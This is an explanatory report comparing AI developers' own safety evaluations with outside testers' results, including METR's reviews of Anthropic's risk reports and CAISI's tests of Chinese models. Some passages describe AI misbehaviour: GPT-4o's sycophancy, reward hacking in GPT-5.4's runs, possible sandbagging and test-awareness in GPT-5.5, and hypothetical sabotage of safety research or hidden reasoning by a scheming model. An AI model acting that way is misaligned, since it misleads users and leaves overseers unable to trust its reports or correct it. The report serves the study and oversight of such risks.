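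A higher score on that test didn't always mean a safer model, either. In one conversation, the system message required the model to speak only in poems, and the user described a friend who seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. This failed the test, but OpenAI sensibly considered it a success for safety.

Automatic grading caused a larger problem. OpenAI measured resistance to misuse with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 versions, and scored only the most harmful tenth of the answers, or roughly 120 of 1,200. If the grader wrongly marks 24 harmless answers as fully harmful, all 24 fall among those 120 and can lower the score by as much as 20 points, whereas an average over all 1,200 answers would drop by 2. After reading a large selection of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grader errors explained most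 of the apparent difference between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader had often mistaken polite redirections for compliance, and Claude gave more of them. OpenAI's correction is more credible because it helped a competitor.

The choice of measure also mattered in the test for made-up facts. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and gave more false answers. A hypothetical model that declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong has an error rate of 50% on the questions it answers. Another that declines 10 and gets 30 of the other 90 wrong gives twice as many false answers, but its error rate is 33%. Each company could truthfully publish the figure that favored its model.

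OpenAI already knew that its own checks could miss sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later because the model flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. Expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it had responded well. User approval was a particularly poor measure of sycophancy because flattery tends to win approval.

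Researchers at Anthropic and AISI have since worked on tests together. Their joint study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes four failures in advanced models that act on their own, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Collaboration may well have improved the study, but a joint study produces one result, so it can't show whether the two organisations would have agreed if they had worked separately.

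### Government testers and Chinese models

Some of the clearest comparisons concern open-weight Chinese models, which outsiders can run on their own computers without the developer's permission.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It found the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, whereas DeepSeek had reported it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 199 points on CAISI's combined scale, where a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 would therefore solve about 76% of the tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving.

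Yet CAISI also reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result as DeepSeek. These are some of CAISI's scores:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% |
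| PortBench (rewriting programs, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly secret) | 46% | 63% |

The same tester, using the same copy of the model, found it level with its rival on some benchmarks and far behind on others. Each side's choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the six-month disagreement. Contamination could explain why V4 did relatively badly on the secret benchmarks, but V4 also did badly on the public hacking puzzles, so it may just be weaker at long practical tasks. CAISI is one country's agency judging another country's product, and it has interests of its own, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the unflattering ones afterwards.

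CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also supported some of the developer's claims but not all. CAISI reproduced the results that Z.ai, a Chinese company, had published on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It thought Z.ai was probably right that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks. Z.ai also placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

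To test the model fairly, CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends, including a prompt for mathematics questions. The scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyberattack capabilities, resistance to hijacking by malicious instructions, and safeguards. Z.ai had published no results on any of these, so no comparison was possible. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyberattacks as Opus 4.6. It found the model's safeguards stronger than those of other Chinese open models in some tests but weaker than those of American models in others.

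Independent testers' scores for dangerous abilities also vary between reports. The July 2026 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives the scores as 32% for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 24% for GLM-5.2. A separate CAISI report that month had given GLM-5.2 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference is small but larger than chance would usually produce, so the set-up or the scoring had probably changed.

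The two institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, so an outside test that measures a model's abilities well can still be a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with it.

Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Both statements can be true because Moonshot was comparing the model with what it would otherwise have been, while AISI was comparing it with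 other companies' models. AISI would need the version from before the reduction to check Moonshot's claim.

### Few true pairs

| Model and measure | Developer's result | Outside tester and access | Outside result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, science questions | Published score | CAISI, on its own servers | Reproduced | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 2 months behind | CAISI, on its own servers | About 8 months behind | No, but on different benchmarks |
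| GLM-5.2, science and mathematics questions | Published scores | CAISI, on its own servers | Reproduced | Yes |
| GLM-5.2, coding | Best open model; between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | CAISI, on its own servers | Probably best open model; below Opus 4.6 | In part |
| GLM-5.2, cyberattacks and safeguards | None published | CAISI, on its own servers | Cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6; safeguards mixed | No comparison |
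| OpenAI's 2025 models, behaviour | Reasoning models more robust | Anthropic, with some safeguards relaxed | Reasoning models more robust | Broadly, according to OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cyberattacks | Too dangerous for public release | AISI, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Took over an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts | In part |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyberattacks | Ability reduced | AISI, on simulated networks | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5 | Different claims |

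Only the two rows marked "Yes" compare scores on the same test, and those tests measure knowledge and mathematics. The table has no case in which a developer and an outsider both published their own scores for the same version of a model on the same test of dangerous abilities or bad behaviour.

Even the agreement in those two rows comes partly from the method. CAISI reran the developers' benchmarks to check that it had set the models up properly, so if the scores had differed, it would presumably have looked for a fault in its own set-up first.

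There is too little evidence to say whether developers tend to understate the dangers of their models, or by how much. When a developer's result differs from an outside tester's, the test, the elicitation and the model version usually differ too. The version alone can matter a good deal. The newer version of Mythos Preview took over AISI's first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Chance could explain that increase, since two equally good versions would produce a difference at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five, but it is less likely to also explain the newer version's success on Cooling Tower. Wessler and colleagues compared a far larger set of tests, of heart models, and the effect of the tester was still uncertain.

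The companies probably hold more pairs of internal and outside test results. The Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of eight developers' models from 2025 and found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Google DeepMind and xAI said they had used outside testers but did not name them. Anthropic received summaries of outsiders' early findings, tried to reproduce them, and compared them with its own investigations, but outsiders do not have that comparison.

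Companies also tend to invite outsiders to add something new. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. It asked outsiders to review this work and suggest changes because few of them had the equipment to repeat it. The review was a reasonable use of their time, but it produced no second measurement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its varied work with outside testers. Companies get credit in this ranking for having outside tests, whether or not the results match their own.

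### Which harms each side reports

For many other harms, developers and outside testers don't study the same subjects. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They graded how detailed the reporting was on seven subjects, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the result and how the testers got it). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

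Those averages exaggerate the difference in quality. A release report scored 0 for every subject it left out, but the team apparently graded outside studies only on the subjects they covered. It found those studies by searching for each subject, and they could not have averaged 2.64 if a paper on bias had also received zeros for privacy and carbon emissions. The comparison mainly shows that developers leave subjects out, while outsiders who choose a subject write about it in detail. (The 0.77 seems to include some later reports by developers, and the release reports alone average about 0.56.) The grades also measure only how much a source discloses, so a detailed account of a bad test could still earn a 3.

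The study's quarterly figures give these averages for release reports:

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.1 |
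| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Different companies released models in the two periods, which could explain some of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found a decline within single companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest.

The team interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Another said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results, or satisfy a regulator. Sensitive content gets the most attention from both sides, which several interviewees attributed to companies' fear for their reputations.

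Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in what developers report. They can test a public model for bias, offensive content or worse performance in some languages, and they now supply most of the detailed evidence on these. They can't measure how much electricity a company used for training, or how much it spent, unless the company releases the underlying data. The least documented subject is the treatment of the people who label data and screen disturbing material. Only about 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned it, and outsiders had published almost nothing about it, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

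## What have outside reviewers concluded about developers' risk reports?

Test results are only part of an AI company's case that its models are safe enough to use. A company can publish the whole case in a risk report, which explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. In its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic defends eight claims about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic then rates the danger with labels such as "low" and "very low".

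Outside reviewers of risk reports work mostly from the developer's own evidence, sometimes with additional unpublished material. The gap between them and the developer is therefore a difference in judgement rather than in test scores. Reviewers may think the danger is greater than the developer does, or they may accept the developer's risk rating but think the argument given doesn't justify it.

Most of the published reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Updates* lists five, all of Anthropic's reports. METR grades the problems it finds by severity. A "significant" issue casts real doubt on one of the developer's claims but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a "critical" issue probably would.

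### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first such report as practice for rules it might later adopt. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning that they act on their own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, plant flaws in safety research or corrupt its successors' training data. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

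METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's conclusion, accepting the first reason for it and mostly accepting the other two. METR's main doubt was about hidden reasoning. A model like Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it acts, so Anthropic expected a harmful plan to show up there. METR replied that simple misaligned reasoning could be "instinctual", so the model could act on a bad goal without writing it down. METR still thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

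Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a scheming model would pretend to be weak. Anthropic thought the model would gain little, because the company gives models that seem incapable fewer tasks, and so fewer chances for sabotage. METR thought a patient model might gain by misleading researchers about how fast AI was improving while it waited for a better opportunity.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments, and METR revised its review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues. The final documents therefore show less disagreement than there was at first. Anthropic also removed some details from the public version of its report, such as how it filters training data. METR saw the full text and judged the cuts small and justified.

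### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic again argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the full report, including five passages that the public version leaves out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, supports the rating but criticises several steps in the argument.

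METR mainly doubted whether Anthropic's behaviour tests were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and it suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident in the rating if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such public use is reasonable evidence, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

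Anthropic prepared a revised report by March 3, and METR reviewed that version too. METR advises readers to use its review of the original report, which records what Anthropic had argued before METR commented.

### The staff survey

METR's next review, of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, was much more critical. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they might improve so fast that people could not keep them safe, and automated research in other fields could help people make weapons. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe, because Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to replace the company's researchers.

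Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule out much, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives several reasons to distrust this result. The most serious is that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, just as they would have if they had put it at zero. A 40% chance of automating a researcher's job within three months would not justify a rating of "very low".

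Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant and said that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, so it would have missed any misreading in the opposite direction among the other 11 employees.

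One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this person as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. The form described the survey as a main input to a decision about the model's risk level, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was already sceptical of such surveys because its own experiments with programmers had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work.

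METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Even if AI can't fully automate research, it may speed it up enormously. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast even though no researcher had been replaced. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, but wanted an argument for it.

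METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk as very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

Anthropic promised to correct the miscounted answer, and METR published a second version of its review that accounted for the expected correction. The other problems with the survey remained. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing.

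### Misalignment in the August report

By August Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). The August report also covers an internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. The public's experience with Opus 4.6 had reassured METR, but nobody outside the company can have such experience with Model 2.

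Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Reviewers in that position can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but they can't easily tell whether that evidence is accurate or complete.

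Anthropic could again have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company read a draft. Anthropic's own list of weaknesses in its argument includes two that METR had raised earlier: the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and they might recognise tests more often. The company also had its own model, Claude, review the argument, but that is not much of an independent check.

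### A factor of two

The sharpest disagreement so far is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, Anthropic has set a threshold that is meant to give early warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models' abilities to be improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI and not, say, from a larger supply of computers. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its reviews of this question and was writing in a personal capacity.)

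In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and kept the risk from automated research at "low". METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

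The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but "not yet" was a poor description of a result so close to the threshold. A reader would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below the threshold, when it privately thought it might be above. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of research speed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR disagrees about whether an early warning was due, because it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Models can cross the threshold while the risk is still low, since an early warning should come before the risk is high.

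### METR's own estimate

METR reviewed the August report, and between August 12 and October 29 Anthropic also gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is therefore an outside analysis of mostly in-house measurements.

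Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly define success and grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence that METR could publish is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Brinsa gives the results.

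| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | "Not yet" 2 |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the benchmark index, October | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
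| Overall judgement of most of the METR team, October | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternative assumptions in the next row fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone can't show whether progress has doubled or hardly changed. METR bases its confidence in a figure near two partly on other evidence.

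The measured speed-up also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. METR noted that Anthropic had made relatively slow progress for a time before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger. But Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above the average for METR's period, a factor of 2 on METR's comparison would be only 1.67 on Anthropic's. METR's estimate therefore does not by itself prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though Cotra thinks it had.

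METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that by October AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in speed. If progress had doubled, for example, then without AI's contribution it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR stressed that its estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed among themselves about how much AI had contributed.

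In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, in keeping with its criticism of the February survey. The figure could still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Cotra points out that models improve through both larger computers and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Under the simple assumptions that the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast, and faster still as the easy ideas ran out.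 Cotra estimates about ten times, with a great deal of uncertainty.

### The redactions

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction affected a conclusion, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

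In 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified. This time, according to Brinsa, it reported the company's reason for the redactions but did not endorse it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

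Outsiders can't fill the gap with public data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The scores of the unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's estimate, since Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

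In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two documents on November 5. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic moved close to METR's view within a week, but it did not concede that METR was right about July. It is also unclear whether METR changed Anthropic's mind, because the first filing came out before METR's documents did. Anthropic had presumably read drafts of them by then, though, since it had to decide on the redactions. The threshold has always covered expected as well as observed progress, but the August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research addressed only observed progress.

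### A fault that Anthropic found itself

In the disputes over automated research, METR found Anthropic's evidence less reassuring than Anthropic did. But the August report also describes a serious failure that Anthropic discovered and disclosed itself.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those that might help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly, and Anthropic admitted that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there were no records of suspicious conversations for anyone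 to notice.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This is fairly reassuring, but the test was in-house and its value depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic also retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog.

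The classifiers were still off when Anthropic published its February risk report. METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it probably would not have found the fault if it had, because a reviewer who relies on a company's account of its safeguards is unlikely to discover that one isn't running if the company doesn't know either. Finding the fault required access to the systems themselves or a check by someone inside the company.

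### Who gets reviewed

Five reviews of one company by one organisation are weak evidence about risk reports in general. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, but its list contains no review of a risk report from any of them. A company that expects a bad review has little reason to invite one, and a company with a veto can stop one. If so, the published reviews would make the industry's reports look better than they are. But the public knows about the miscounted survey answer and the private estimate of nearly two only because Anthropic let METR look, and companies that have not allowed this may have made the same mistakes.

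## What makes an outside test trustworthy, and what narrows the gap?

When a developer's score and an outsider's score differ, either may be wrong. The outsider has less reason to inflate the score, but may test a version that nobody uses, ask unusual questions, run out of time, or fail to bring out what the model can do.

### Chatbots and voting questions

Several groups have tested how well chatbots answer Americans' questions about elections, and their results range from no errors to a 90% failure rate.

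The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) describes an early test in which experts, including election officials, judged leading models' answers. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers Google's AI search and ChatGPT, starting with 497 answers collected in September and October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, some about elections. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, tested six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) gives the main result of a new study, apparently ISD's.

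| Date | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Experts rated the answer inaccurate | 50% |
| Autumn 2025 | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| Winter 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% for both |
| May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| May 2026 | Inaccurate, biased or badly sourced | 90% |
| September 2026 | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |

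Better models can explain some of the fall after 2024, but not why the rate was zero in the winter and 36% in May. The testers asked different questions and counted different things as failures. In the States United Democracy Center test, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in nearly 90% of its answers about races for governor. Those answers would fail only if the tester counted omissions as well as false statements.

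The product can also change during a test. Around February 2, 2026, Google's AI search began replacing some written answers with lists of links, especially on elections. A list of links can hardly contain a factual error, so part of Google's improvement may have come from answering fewer questions.

The choice of states also matters. ISD collected 400 answers from each model about ten states, chosen partly because their voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Choosing states this way helps find mistakes, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how often the average voter gets a wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 30% of the time in those ten states and 15% of the time in the other 40. If each state accounts for the same number of questions, the national error rate is 18%, and reporting 30% as the national rate would overstate it by two thirds.

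Finally, it matters which version of a system is tested. The 2024 team used the interfaces that companies provide for software developers, and acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the public websites. A consumer chatbot may add instructions, web searches and safeguards that the bare model lacks. For example, OpenAI announced in October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT now includes voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials. A test through the developer interface would probably miss this information, as would a test of the website in September.

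If a company objects that the tester used the wrong interface, the tester can put some of the same questions to the website and compare the results, but a small check is weak evidence. With 50 questions and an error rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the website's true error rate could be 20% even if it measured 30%. With 400 questions, the margin is about 4.5 points. Using identical questions on both interfaces makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question is then hard for both.

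### What OpenAI asks of outside testers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises testers to decide what they want to show before they choose a set-up.

To find out what a model can do, a tester should use the best harness and the largest budget that a capable user might have. To compare models, the tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness for all of them or a fixed set chosen beforehand. To find out whether safeguards hold, the tester should imitate the strongest realistic attacker. A fair comparison can underestimate how dangerous a model is if the shared harness lacks something that model needs. GPT-5.5, for instance, did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session so that the model kept track of what mattered.

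The token budget can matter as much. In AISI's simulated attacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI says testers should describe such a score as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works in only 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, for example, an attacker who keeps trying would pay $2,500 on average for a success.

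Independent evaluators can also overstate a model's ability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given reliability. At first, GPT-5.4 seemed to have a horizon of about 13 hours. People who reviewed the successful runs found that some involved reward hacking, meaning the model exploited a flaw in the task or scoring instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

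In another case, the checks weakened a reassuring result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested GPT-5.5 in a scenario where a high score might stop its release or cause its developers to remove the ability. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be sandbagging. But its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of these samples and none of the comparison samples.

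OpenAI wants reports to state the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system and its safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods, and how the tester looked for such faults. This is good advice, and following much of it would make OpenAI's own models look more dangerous, so it's hard to dismiss as self-serving. But its use of Codex, its own coding tool, as an example of a common harness for comparing different companies' models deserves some suspicion, because OpenAI's models may be better adapted to that tool than its rivals' are. The playbook doesn't settle how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, and it doesn't discuss who should pay outside testers or who may edit their reports.

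### Time and access

Outsiders can follow such advice only if the developer gives them enough access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, based on earlier studies and discussions with experts.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
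|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see the probability of each possible next word and some internal signals, and train the model further | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests and how precise the results are | A large jump in ability |
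| AL3 | See and change all internal signals, and test the safety classifiers directly | Comprehensive, including full internal reports and transcripts | A release decision that depends on the results |

More access helps partly because rare behaviour is hard to find through conversations alone. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 1,000, and a tester can run 500 conversations a week. The tester has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour after one week, and a 14% chance after four. If the dangerous behaviour is a particular short answer, a tester with AL2 access may not need to wait for it to appear, because the tester can read its likelihood from the model's probabilities.

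Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues argue that a tester with less than about three weeks can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repair those that fail. Over a longer period, however, the developer may go on changing the model, so the version that outsiders tested may differ from the one the public gets.

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much an outside tester may rely on the developer. METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the developer interface and ran a few tests. It based its assessment mainly on its own knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The observations on Mythos 5.2 that METR (2026) published in November dated from September 23 and were about a snapshot it elsewhere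 calls "Model 3 Early".

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can retrain a model or inspect its classifiers learns things that would help an attacker, and one who works for several companies may carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, and recording which files they open.

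Withholding information also makes results harder to compare. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is better than silence, but readers can't tell from it how close the two sets of results were, or even whether they measured the same thing.

### Who pays, and who can edit the report?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for independence. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and funding. They must also be able to repeat the test and continue their work when the next model comes out.

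Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, data or model access were at most partly independent. They also studied three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. An evaluator that designs tasks but doesn't run the model has to rely on someone else for the results.

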